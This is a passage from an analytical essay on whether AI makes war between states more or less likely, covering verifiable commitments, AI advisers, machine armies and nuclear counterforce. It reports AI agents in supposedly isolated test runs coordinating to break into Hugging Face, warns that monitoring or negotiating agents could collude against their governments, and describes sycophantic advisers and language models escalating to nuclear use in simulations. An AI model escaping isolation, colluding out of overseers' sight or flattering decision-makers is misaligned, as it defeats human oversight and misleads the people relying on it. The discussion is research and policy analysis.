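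Inspectors who could verify compute might confirm that a particular data centre ran the agreed program, but the promise would cover only the equipment connected to that centre. A government could keep a second data centre in a mountain, or a missile brigade that takes orders by telephone. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* argues that pacts would be hard to enforce if advanced AI could attack without detection and if states could copy it for almost nothing. States may be unable to detect a test of an AI weapon, although they can detect a missile test.

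Negotiators can verify some promises without reading any code. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. Checking afterwards works well for a promise to withdraw troops from a border, because a satellite can photograph an empty barracks. It works less well for a promise not to launch a surprise attack, since the victim might learn of the breach too late to respond.

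Leaders would also have to give up some control. If a president can switch the program off, a rival still has to trust the president. Removing that power makes the promise more credible, but it leaves the country stuck with any mistake in the software. Few governments would accept this for nuclear forces, though they might for something limited, such as releasing money from a joint account when sensors show that a ceasefire has held.

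A government may be honest about the program and still fail to control the AI that acts for it. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Duclaux and colleagues note that some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, which seemed irrational for them individually. These agents did not represent a government, and developers will try to prevent a repeat. But a leading AI company lost control of its own agents, and a foreign ministry would have no obvious advantage in controlling the agents it used.

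Even a small risk of this kind can give a state reason to abandon an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose being attacked while refraining gave a payoff of −100 instead of 0, as it might with nuclear weapons. If A believes B's systems will attack despite the agreement with probability *q*, refraining is worth 3 − 103*q* to A, and attacking is worth 1. A should abandon the agreement once *q* is above about 2 per cent, even if B sincerely intends to keep it.

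The agents might also collude against the governments that sent them. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other. They treat this as a warning, because AI systems assigned to check each other's work could collude in the same way. Two negotiating agents that understood each other well might reach a settlement that neither government would have approved. The settlement could still keep the peace, but a government that suspected collusion would have good reason to reject it.

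### Testing the deals and the promises

An experiment on finding deals should give the parties something important to hide. Researchers could repeat Hale and Gratch's comparison using experienced diplomats on both sides and a mediator that knows only what the parties choose to reveal. Military strength would be secret in some negotiations, and only the costs of war in others. If AI mediation reduced deadlocks when only the costs were secret, but not when strength was, the results would fit the theory. If it reduced deadlocks about equally in both cases, the theory would be missing something that AI does well, perhaps calming people down.

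Binding promises need a harsher test. One team would write a program to keep an agreement, and a rival team would be paid to break the agreement without detection. The rival could swap the code, use equipment outside the agreement or trick the program into acting as if the other side had cheated first. The test should measure the rate of undetected breaches and compare it with the rate that would make a cautious government withdraw. A program that passed could manage agreements where failure would do little harm, such as fishing quotas or prisoner exchanges.

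If governments began to use such programs, researchers could check whether the resulting agreements broke down less often than similar agreements that were only signed. Governments would probably try the programs first with rivals they already half trusted, which would make the programs look more effective than they are. A fairer comparison would use pairs of states that had repeatedly broken agreements with each other. The idea would look weaker if governments mostly used the technology to make irrevocable demands, or if there were more crises in which both sides committed themselves before either could verify what the other had done.

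## Would AI advisers and machine armies make leaders slower to fight?

An AI negotiator can help only a government that wants a settlement. A leader may reject a good one because she expects to win quickly, or because she won't be risking her own life. AI advisers might correct her overconfidence, but armies of machines could make war more tempting by reducing the number of her soldiers who would die.

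### What a good adviser could correct

Fearon left simple mistakes out of his theory, although he suspected they matter a lot. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that wars often start because an attacker expects a new technology to bring an easy victory. Germany trusted its railways and industry in 1914. American leaders expected helicopters and bombing to defeat the Viet Cong, and in 2003 they hoped precision weapons would make Iraq a "cakewalk". The attacker was wrong in all of these examples, but the commentary accepts that quick victories do sometimes happen.

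In 2016 Kareem Ayoub and Kenneth Payne suggested that AI could advise strategists without some of the biases of human judgement, and Amelia Arsenault and Sarah Kreps have raised a similar possibility. An AI adviser doesn't get tired or frightened, and it has no career to lose by contradicting a president. The philosopher Karina Vold thinks AI could narrow down a commander's options, help the commander picture how events might unfold, and make up for the commander's fatigue, as summarised in *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026).

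Such advice wouldn't have to be perfect. In the basic example, A and B cannot agree if B's leader puts B's chance of winning at 0.7 when it is really 0.4. If an adviser persuaded the leader that it was 0.6, B would demand only 45 and a settlement would be possible, even though the leader was still too optimistic.

AI could also encourage the overconfidence it is supposed to correct, since the governments most impressed by their AI advisers may also have the most confidence in their AI weapons. Brookings warns that because AI speeds up war and attacks on command systems, it might seem to offer a quick way to remove an enemy's leadership.

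### Deference, flattery and speed

People tend to accept a computer's output, a habit researchers call automation bias. Erskine and Miller think language models make this bias worse because they write like people, which leads users to credit them with human judgement. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller argue that human control is not enough if the human only approves a recommendation without being able to understand or check it.

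Leaders may also receive recommendations from several AI systems. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which cooperate badly and could each run their own. If the systems gave conflicting advice, a president could follow whichever matched her own view.

A single AI adviser might agree with a leader even when her plan is bad. Companies train language models partly on people's ratings, and people often prefer answers that support their own views. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it was too flattering. Suppose half of the war plans a leader considers would work. An honest adviser approves 80 per cent of the good plans and 20 per cent of the bad ones, so a plan it approves has an 80 per cent chance of working. A flattering adviser approves the same share of good plans but 70 per cent of the bad ones, so a plan it approves has only a 53 per cent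 chance, barely above the original 50. A leader who thinks the flattering adviser is honest will put the chance at 80 per cent and attack with far too much confidence.

AI could give leaders more time to think by doing a week of staff work in an hour, but that extra time may disappear if rivals also act faster. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) imagines AI systems making dozens of strategic moves a day against each other while leaders are afraid to intervene. In his trials with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, the models could still get drawn into a spiral of moves and countermoves despite their knowledge of the risks of escalation. He calls this evidence anecdotal.

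### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested how language models behave when they have to make such decisions themselves. They had a model run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, and tried five models in three scenarios, running each combination ten times. Tension tended to rise, sometimes suddenly, even in the scenario that began without a conflict. In that scenario, 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, or more than one per simulation. A version of GPT-4 without safety training took nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time, and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took no nuclear actions.

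Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models learned to escalate from the scholarly literature on war, which covers how crises get worse much more than how they calm down. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the texts that were supposed to improve an AI adviser's judgment could bias it toward escalation.

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) tested which considerations make a model more willing to go to war. He told GPT-4o-mini that it led a nuclear-armed power and asked whether it would invade, on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely). He varied seven facts across five scenarios, which made 640 versions, and ran each one 100 times. The average score was 34.9, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50.

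| Change in the facts | Average change in the score |
|---|---|
| Public support of 65% instead of 25% | +25.6 |
| Chance of quick victory of at least 70% instead of at most 30% | +22.9 |
| Universal instead of limited international condemnation | −8.9 |
| At least 10,000 deaths among its own troops instead of at most 1,000 | −7.6 |
| Severe instead of modest economic damage | −6.5 |
| At least 10,000 civilian deaths instead of at most 5,000 | −5.7 |

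An adviser with these priorities would give more weight to a war's popularity than to its death toll. Chupilkin tried four other models on one scenario, and their average scores ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. A closing opportunity to attack, which is the rationale for preventive war, raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's score by 19 points but hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's.

Kenneth Payne, who had co-written the hopeful 2016 article, later tested newer models in simulated nuclear crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) reports 21 games, totalling 329 turns, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival superpowers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, once because Gemini chose it and twice because the simulation's random accidents escalated GPT-5.2's actions beyond what it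 had chosen. No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing.

These figures depend as much on the game as on the models. Payne's rules gave territory to the side that escalated further, and enough territory won the game. The models also read that one of the two leaders was erratic and tolerated high risk. In Touchent (2026), *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, the rules favour nuclear war even more strongly. A model advises a country that can destroy its opponent without retaliation, and it is told that the country's leaders expect to win.

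GPT-5.2 took part in three of the recent studies, so its results show how much the set-up matters.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a superpower | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a superpower | Every game |
| Touchent | Advise a country that is safe from retaliation | 93–100% of runs |

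Language can also affect whether a model launches. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones, where its output often included moral concerns about killing millions. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language.

The study by Jensen and colleagues is the largest, with eight models and about 380,000 answers. In its 76 crisis scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. They did so in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. The gap could reflect prejudice or real differences in nuclear strategy. When the researchers asked a model the same question five times, it gave the same answer every time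 in only 43 per cent of cases. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who wants that answer and asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting it at least once.

These studies don't show how often a president with an AI adviser would go to war. In most of them the model acts as the leader, whereas a real adviser would answer follow-up questions and compete with generals and diplomats. The models' escalation would also matter less if people did the same in such games. But Reid Pauly found that American officials and officers who played Cold War crisis games were usually reluctant to use nuclear weapons. When Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, the models' responses could be more aggressive. Both comparisons are evidence against the idea that today's models would calm their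 users, though companies have released newer models since these studies. The models' instability is a more basic problem, because an adviser whose answer depends on chance or on the wording or language of the question cannot reliably correct anyone's judgement.

### Leaders who do not pay for their wars

Even perfect advice would not restrain a leader who profits from a war that harms her country. Fearon set such cases aside, but Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli built a model of them in 2007. They call a leader politically biased if her share of the gains from war differs from her share of the costs. In their model, some payment from one country to the other will always prevent war if neither leader is biased and both can rely on agreements, but no payment will if one of them is biased enough.

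Suppose that A's president enjoys a tenth of whatever A gains by treaty and suffers a tenth of what A loses in war, but gets 15 per cent of anything A conquers, perhaps because victory would win her an election. In the basic example, war is worth 0.15 × 60 − 0.10 × 10 = 8 to her. A treaty would have to give A at least 80 to be worth as much to her, but B will concede no more than 75. Her extra gain from conquest therefore causes a war, even though neither side has a secret or doubts the other's promises. If she instead got only a tenth of any conquest but escaped most of the costs of war, the bargaining range would shrink without disappearing.

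Even if an AI adviser predicted exactly how many soldiers would die, this president would still attack. Whether AI advice restrains her depends on who else sees it. If parliament and the press could read the same forecast, they could hold her accountable for ignoring it, but governments usually keep such documents secret.

Jackson and Morelli also found that when countries can bargain over payments, at least one of them will choose a biased leader, because a leader who is keen to fight can extract more from the other side. Governments might choose aggressive AI advisers for the same reason. GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model in Payne's games without a deadline. It lost all four of those games against other models, because they learned that they could safely push it. A defence ministry that read those results might well choose a more aggressive model.

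### When machines do the fighting

Machines could lower the costs of war for everyone in a country, including its leader. If the two sides' costs in the basic example fell from 10 and 15 to 2 and 3, the bargaining range would shrink from 25 to 5.

| | War costs 10 and 15 | War costs 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions that both sides prefer to war (A's share) | 50–75 | 58–63 |
| Combined overconfidence that rules out a deal | More than 0.25 | More than 0.05 |
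| First-strike advantage that rules out a stable division | More than 0.25 | More than 0.05 |
| Share of conquests at which A's president rejects every treaty | More than 14.2% | More than 10.8% |

Combined overconfidence is the amount by which the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1. If A puts its chance at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.5, their combined overconfidence is 0.1. They could still find a deal with the old costs, but not with the new ones.

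Leaders are also more willing to risk war when fighting would do their side less damage. In the earlier example, where B is either strong or weak and each side loses 10 by fighting, A risks a low offer only if it thinks B is more likely to be weak than strong. If each side lost only 2, A would risk a low offer whenever it thought there was more than a one in six chance that B was weak.

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, models a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons could make war more likely in three ways, none of them certain: by improving the attacker's chance of success, reducing the economic cost of fighting, or increasing the political benefits. It advises the United States to develop technology that makes victory more likely and mobilisation cheaper, instead of technology that reduces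 the economic cost of fighting. Rivals would then find American promises to defend other countries more credible and be less likely to attack. A survey for the dissertation found that robots had no significant effect on Russians' support for a proposed intervention, and that moral arguments had the most influence.

Other evidence suggests that deaths do affect public support. John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time total casualties rose tenfold. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler later argued that Americans will tolerate many deaths if they expect to win. In either case, a war fought with machines should keep public support for longer, unless the public starts to weigh the financial cost or the deaths on the other side. Low risk to troops can also loosen legal limits on a leader. In 2011 the Obama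 administration argued that it could continue bombing Libya without approval from Congress, partly because American troops were in little danger.

However, a government that loses only a machine may find it easier not to retaliate. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off an air strike, saying that about 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In war games that Erik Lin-Greenberg ran, players retaliated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. Machines might therefore make the use of force more frequent but less likely to grow into war.

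### Why would the loser stop?

More frequent wars might be acceptable if machines fought them in empty places and the losing government then gave up. The Greeks and Trojans try something similar in the *Iliad*, when they agree to settle their war by a duel between Menelaus and Paris. Paris loses, but a goddess carries him off, and the armies are soon fighting again.

A government whose machines had lost would stop fighting only if it expected to do worse by continuing. Suppose B could fight on with human soldiers, with a 0.3 chance of keeping the whole territory, but would lose 20 in the fighting. Continuing would be worth 30 − 20 = 10 to B, so A would have to leave it at least that much. The battle between the machines would change the terms of the bargain but not settle it. If B had nuclear weapons, it could demand more. The result would be final only if people had no chance against the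 surviving machines, and then B would also have no protection against later demands. A could promise to take only the disputed territory, but B would have no reason to believe it.

Each side would therefore keep machines in reserve, build factories to replace its losses, and try to destroy the other's factories. Many of the factories would be near cities and on the same power supply, so a war that began in the desert could soon kill civilians.

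Even if machine armies greatly reduced the deaths in a typical war, total deaths could rise. Suppose, as an invented example, that two nuclear powers have a 2 per cent chance of war each year and that a typical war kills a million people. Machine armies raise the chance to 10 per cent but cut the deaths in a typical war to 100,000. Expected deaths fall from 20,000 a year to 10,000. But suppose one war in twenty, with or without machines, becomes a nuclear war that kills 50 million. Expected deaths are then about 69,000 a year without machines and 260,000 with them. In this example, machine armies would save lives only if they also made each war much less likely to turn nuclear.

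### Testing advisers and machines

Researchers could test AI advice on historical cases, disguised well enough that the AI would not recognise them. Experienced officials would read what a government knew on the eve of an attack and decide whether to go ahead. Some would have an AI adviser, others a human staff and the rest no help. The cases should include attacks that succeeded quickly as well as disasters. If AI advice corrects leaders' judgement, officials who receive it should estimate the length and cost of the war more accurately, and should call off more of the disasters than of the successes. An adviser that discouraged every attack would make officials more cautious without improving their judgement.

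Half of the officials should tell the AI beforehand that they want to attack. If it then rates their chances higher than it does for the other half, it is flattering them. Officials should also ask the same question several times and in different languages to see whether the answer changes. An adviser that failed these checks could make a confident leader more confident, even if its forecasts were good on average.

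The best evidence on machine armies would come from comparing how one government responds to similar provocations when it can send machines and when it has to send people. Governments probably choose machines for the more dangerous missions, so a fair comparison would need cases in which something else decided the choice, such as whether a drone base was within range. Researchers should count how often the government used force and how often fighting followed the loss of a machine or a crew. If the government used force more often with machines and the clashes grew into wars at the same rate, using machines would have made war more likely. If the clashes with machines hardly ever grew into wars, the ease of accepting a lost machine might do more to prevent war than the fear of casualties does.

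## Would AI favour defence over attack?

Armies of machines might still make war rarer if they were much better at stopping an attack than at carrying one out. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained why this difference matters in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours usually become less safe, so they arm too, and all of them can end up worse off even if none wanted to attack. Jervis argued that this security dilemma is mildest when defending is easier than attacking, and when other states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones.

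| | Others cannot tell defensive forces from offensive ones | Others can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Attack is easier | The most dangerous case: states that only want safety need the same forces as aggressors and may feel they must strike first | Aggression can pay, but an aggressor's build-up gives warning |
| Defence is easier | States still alarm each other, but each can usually protect itself without making the others much less safe | The safest case: peaceful states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

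### When striking first pays too well

A large enough first-strike advantage can leave no division that both sides will keep, as in the earlier example of pre-emptive war. Suppose A wins 80 per cent of the time when it strikes first, and B wins 60 per cent of the time when it does. With the usual costs of war, 10 for A and 15 for B, attacking is worth 70 to A and 45 to B. The total of 115 is more than the 100 in dispute. If better defences cut the attacker's chances of winning to 70 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B, attacking is worth 60 to A and 35 to B, and any division that gives A between 60 and 65 is stable.

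In this example, an offensive advantage means that whoever attacks is more likely to win. Fearon pointed out that it can also mean that attackers suffer less. If A wins 60 per cent of the time whoever starts the war, but A's losses when it attacks are only 4 and B's only 6, they need 56 and 34 respectively to keep the peace. The range of stable deals shrinks, but some will remain as long as attackers suffer some losses. New weapons might also make wars more decisive, ending in total victory or defeat instead of a small change to the border. A government that cares most about survival could then be less willing to fight. AI that made wars short and decisive might therefore deter cautious governments, though it might attract reckless ones.

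### The case for an AI that defends

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants engineers to deliberately shift the balance towards defence. In *d/acc* (2025), short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", he proposes speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, provided that they don't hand more power to a central authority. Examples include air filters, open-source vaccines and more secure software. He thinks free societies do best where defence is easy, as in Switzerland. Where attack is easy, he expects either repeated catastrophes or a "protector" who takes power permanently.

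Most of his examples concern epidemics, hackers and disinformation, so they bear only indirectly on war between powers. The objection he found most compelling is that superintelligence might arrive within about six years, before anyone could build enough defences. If legal liability for AI developers and users were not enough, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. He also thinks that militaries are the most likely source of an AI disaster and that safety laws usually exempt them. This is a serious problem if his programme is meant to prevent war, because militaries decide which weapons to build and can use the same AI for attack.

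In his chapter for Perry World House, Fearon guesses that AI will favour the defender on land, even if nobody intends it to. AI should improve surveillance and targeting for both sides, but an attacker has to leave cover and cross open ground, where accurate fire can reach it. The attacker could use the same accuracy to force the defenders to stay under cover, but Fearon sees no reason why this would help the attacker more than firing at exposed troops helps the defender. He adds that defenders might also have much smarter mines.

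### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine mostly supports Fearon's guess. By 2025 drones were watching and striking almost anything that moved within at least ten kilometres of the front line. Russia attacked all year, often with a few men at a time on foot or on motorcycles, but by common estimates took less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory. People still fly most of these drones, so the war is better evidence about cheap, accurate weapons than about AI.

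Drones have also helped attackers, including Azerbaijan, which Fearon notes used them to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that Armenians had held since the 1990s. Whether drones favour the attacker may depend on how well the defender has prepared. The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that breakthroughs are exceptionally difficult against an army that spreads out, hides and gives up ground slowly. Both sides in Ukraine have answered drones with jamming and netting. Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between modern armies and unprepared ones, but to help a modern army much less against another advanced one. Enemy fire would destroy machines so quickly that success would depend on how fast factories could replace them.

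On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with more than a hundred small drones that it had smuggled there in trucks. American officials estimated that Russia lost about ten aircraft, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. The attackers did not have to cross open ground, because they did not intend to hold the bases. A country can hold a trench easily and still struggle to protect everything valuable behind it. Such raids take no territory, but they could tempt a government to strike first if it expected to disable the enemy's best weapons on the first day. Fearon sees a similar danger in the western Pacific, where better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

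Strong defence can even help an aggressor that moves before anyone is ready. Russia fortified the land it had seized in 2022, and Ukraine's 2023 counter-offensive failed to break through. A state that takes an undefended district gains a defender's advantages as soon as it digs in. Altman found that small seizures of ungarrisoned land have been common since 1945, and easy defence would do little to discourage them.

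### Faster break-ins and slow repairs

Attackers and defenders of computer networks look for the same flaws, so AI that finds them can help either side. But a defender can search its own code before releasing it. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and repaired 43 of them.

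But a software patch protects nobody until people install it. Microsoft issued one for a flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers, including some in British hospitals. A published patch can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. If they need 30 days to exploit it and a power company takes 60 days to install the patch, the company is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 59, unless AI also speeds up installation.

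In November 2025 Weisiger observed that cyber attacks had never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to try. AI agents have since broken into Hugging Face, which shows that AI can attack real companies. But critical military systems are often separated from outside networks by an air gap, and Weisiger thinks even a superhuman attacker would have no reliable way across one. Fearon adds that if both sides had the same AI, one that greatly improved attacks should also make it much easier to find and remove intruders, so the net effect is unclear.

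AI for cyber security largely fails to meet Jervis's other condition, that states can tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones. A government can use the same system to find flaws it will repair and flaws it will save for an attack. A rival that learns of the system cannot tell which use the government intends.

### Vaccines can help an attacker too

Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042. Scientists identify the virus's genetic sequence, pocket air testers get an update that detects it, and instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. The disease disappears in two months, because filtered air has already slowed its spread and enough people wear masks or stay at home. Defences today are much slower. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines to complete large trials, which were developed in record time, reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's sequence.

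AI is already helping both attackers and defenders. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI could redesign known toxins so that the screening software used by DNA suppliers often missed them. After an update, the software detected about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work as toxins. The defenders could make this update because they knew about the weakness, which an attacker would have kept secret.

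Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups using biological weapons than about states doing so. He thinks that if AI let anyone make a deadly, highly infectious germ, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. An attacker would still have to manufacture and deliver the weapon, and experts disagree about whether AI could design a germ that causes a pandemic. States would also have to fear retaliation and protect their own people from infection.

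A government that secretly vaccinated its own population could release a disease it would otherwise be afraid to use. If the vaccine's recipe were public, as Buterin wants, the intended victims could protect themselves too. A countermeasure's effect on peace therefore depends on who has it as well as on how good it is.

### Can AI disarm a nuclear power?

Even if AI did favour attackers in all these areas, Fearon thinks a nuclear-armed state would remain dangerous to invade. A country once had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but a state with nuclear weapons can destroy an invader's cities even if it is losing the war. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion.

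Fearon compares older wars between major powers to wrestling matches, in which size, strength and skill decide the result. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may win even if its army is weaker. AI might give one country a far larger economy and better weapons, but this would not let it safely march on a nuclear rival's capital or force the rival to give up something vital.

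AI could change this only by making possible a disarming first strike or an almost perfect defence against nuclear attack. Fearon considers both very unlikely. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. A defender could also use decoys, or even move missile submarines into lakes where enemy navies cannot follow, such as Lake Baikal in Russia.

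A cyber attack on a rival's command system would probably disable it only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Better air gaps and printed tables of random codes would make the cyber attack harder. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail leaders and officers, but he thinks that if such an AI existed, nuclear weapons might not be among the world's five worst problems.

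The table shows how difficult a disarming strike would be if the defender had 100 nuclear weapons and the attacker had the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Weapons expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each weapon, the attacker would probably face some retaliation. If the defender had 200 weapons instead of 100, the attacker's chance of destroying them all would fall from 37 per cent to 13. With only 20 weapons, that chance would be 82 per cent, so Fearon's argument is weaker for small arsenals such as North Korea's. These figures also assume that failures are independent, which real failures would not be. If the attacker misunderstood how the enemy hides its submarines, it might miss all of them, and it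 might not discover the mistake until after the strike.

### The argument that hiding is getting harder

States have protected their nuclear weapons mainly by hardening, such as burying missiles under concrete, and by concealment. *AI and ISR*, an essay on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, describes concealment as cheaper and often stronger, since a weapon that nobody can find doesn't need hardening. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is weakening both defences against counterforce, which means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons instead of its cities. Lieber's talk of the same title attributes the change to accurate weapons, which defeat hardening, and remote sensing, which defeats concealment. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could also let one power disarm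 another.

Much of the disagreement is about how effective a first strike must be to matter. Against 100 weapons, raising the chance of destroying each one from 90 to 99 per cent reduces the expected number of survivors from ten to one. A government that required certainty would still refuse to attack, but one that already thought nuclear war was coming might see a chance to save several of its cities. Fearon accepts that AI could improve a first strike against unchanged forces, but he expects the threatened state to respond in time. He thinks a planned attack is unlikely and worries more that, in a crisis, each side might fear the other was about to strike. Weisiger also doubts that a disarming strike is possible, because he thinks nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find.

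Governments have not given up on counterforce. CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports that American strategy keeps a role for "damage limitation", which means destroying enemy nuclear weapons to reduce the harm they can do. Lieber and Press recommend that the United States improve its counterforce abilities and avoid reducing its arsenal. But in *Optimal Deterrence*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Acton argues that targeting opponents' nuclear forces adds to the risks of escalation, a new arms race and the spread of nuclear weapons.

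A secure arsenal might also fail to keep a conventional war from turning nuclear. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) argues that deterring nuclear use during such wars will be much harder than most analysts believe. In Fearon's auction, if one army used AI to win quickly, its opponent could have nothing left to bid except a greater risk of nuclear war.

### Why a shield can look like a threat

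A missile shield is defensive, but it can make a first strike more attractive because it protects its owner best after the owner has attacked. Suppose there are two powers, A and B, and A could destroy 95 per cent of B's 200 warheads in a surprise attack. B could still fire the remaining ten at A's cities, which may be enough to deter A. If A then builds a shield that stops 80 per cent of incoming warheads, only two of those ten would get through. If B fired all 200 first, 40 would get through, and probably more, because so many warheads could overwhelm the shield.

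B cannot tell whether A built the shield for safety or to prepare an attack. B would now need 1,000 warheads instead of 200 to be able to hit A with ten after a first strike. It might also launch at the first sign of an attack, which would make a false alarm more dangerous. NDU Press' *WMD* (2025) warns that if one great power pursues "deterrence by denial" (convincing enemies that their attacks would fail), it could bring a new nuclear arms race and more dangerous crises.

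Fearon doubts that AI could ever make a missile shield close to perfect. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys would multiply the number of objects to track. A country that could not get its missiles through might smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's cities or send them by sea. American missile defences seem to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel long distances. A shield might therefore leave a country almost as vulnerable as before, but to weapons that are harder to monitor. If both sides had equally good shields, the shields would be less threatening, but each side would have to trust that the other's was no better.

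### Does the balance predict war?

Scholars disagree about whether easier defence has made war rarer. In 1998 Stephen Van Evera defended the theory that war is more likely when conquest is easy. He thought the theory explained opportunistic expansion, expansion out of fear, and first strikes, among other behaviour. Statistical tests have produced different results. Karen Ruth Adams found that great powers attacked more often in periods when she judged that offence had the advantage, but Yoav Gortzak, Yoram Haftel and Kevin Sweeney found little connection between conflict and the balance between offence and defence. The balance is hard to measure because the same tank can lead an invasion or repel one, and because terrain and training affect the result as much as technology does.

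Easier defence may also have unwelcome effects. Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that it encourages all states, even aggressive ones, to buy defensive weapons, so buying them no longer proves that a state is peaceful. States then have to make large concessions to show good intentions. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence has a large advantage, and their welfare falls and then partly recovers as the balance moves towards attack. If attack is already very easy, a small improvement in defence could therefore leave them worse off.

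Leaders also act on their beliefs about the balance between attack and defence. In 1914 most general staffs planned for rapid offensives, although Bloch had described the advantages of entrenched defenders sixteen years earlier. In the numerical example, suppose the true chance of winning by striking first is 70 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B, so a stable deal is possible. If each leader overestimates his chance by ten points, they act as if the figures were 80 and 60, and no deal is stable.

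Fearon thought that even 1914 was not a pure case of this kind. Fear that the other side would strike first became important only late in the crisis, and governments also worried about the political cost of attacking first. Still, Van Evera considered false beliefs in the power of attack an urgent problem, with no obvious solution because their causes are obscure. Weisiger thinks military AI will be destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about how quickly it will change war. Companies that sell AI weapons have a commercial reason to make such claims.

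### Testing the balance and its effects

Armies could measure the balance between attack and defence on land by giving both sides in an exercise the same AI and the same budget, then recording how much it costs to take a defended position. They should repeat the exercise with raids on bases and factories, because defenders might do well in one and badly in the other. For computer networks, the useful measure is how long important systems stay exposed after someone discovers a flaw. Health services could rehearse an outbreak with a harmless microbe and time how long they take to detect it and get protection to the public. Defence would be gaining if these times fell faster than attackers' preparation times.

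Nobody can rehearse a disarming nuclear strike, but a country can test the hardest part, finding the weapons, by having AI search for its own submarines and mobile launchers. If the AI kept missing some of them even after years of improvement, that would support Fearon, while finding nearly all of them despite decoys would support Lieber and Press. Governments would keep the results secret, but outsiders might notice if those governments began to disperse more weapons or keep more missiles ready to launch at short notice.

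Researchers would need military plans as well as measurements of the weapons to test whether easier defence makes war less likely. If defence became easier and general staffs dropped their plans for quick offensives, disputes should lead to fewer invasions of well-defended countries, though raids and seizures of unguarded land might continue. Countries without nuclear weapons would provide the clearest evidence, because nuclear weapons could explain a decline in invasions that occurred only among nuclear powers.

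## Can peace hold while one power pulls ahead in AI?

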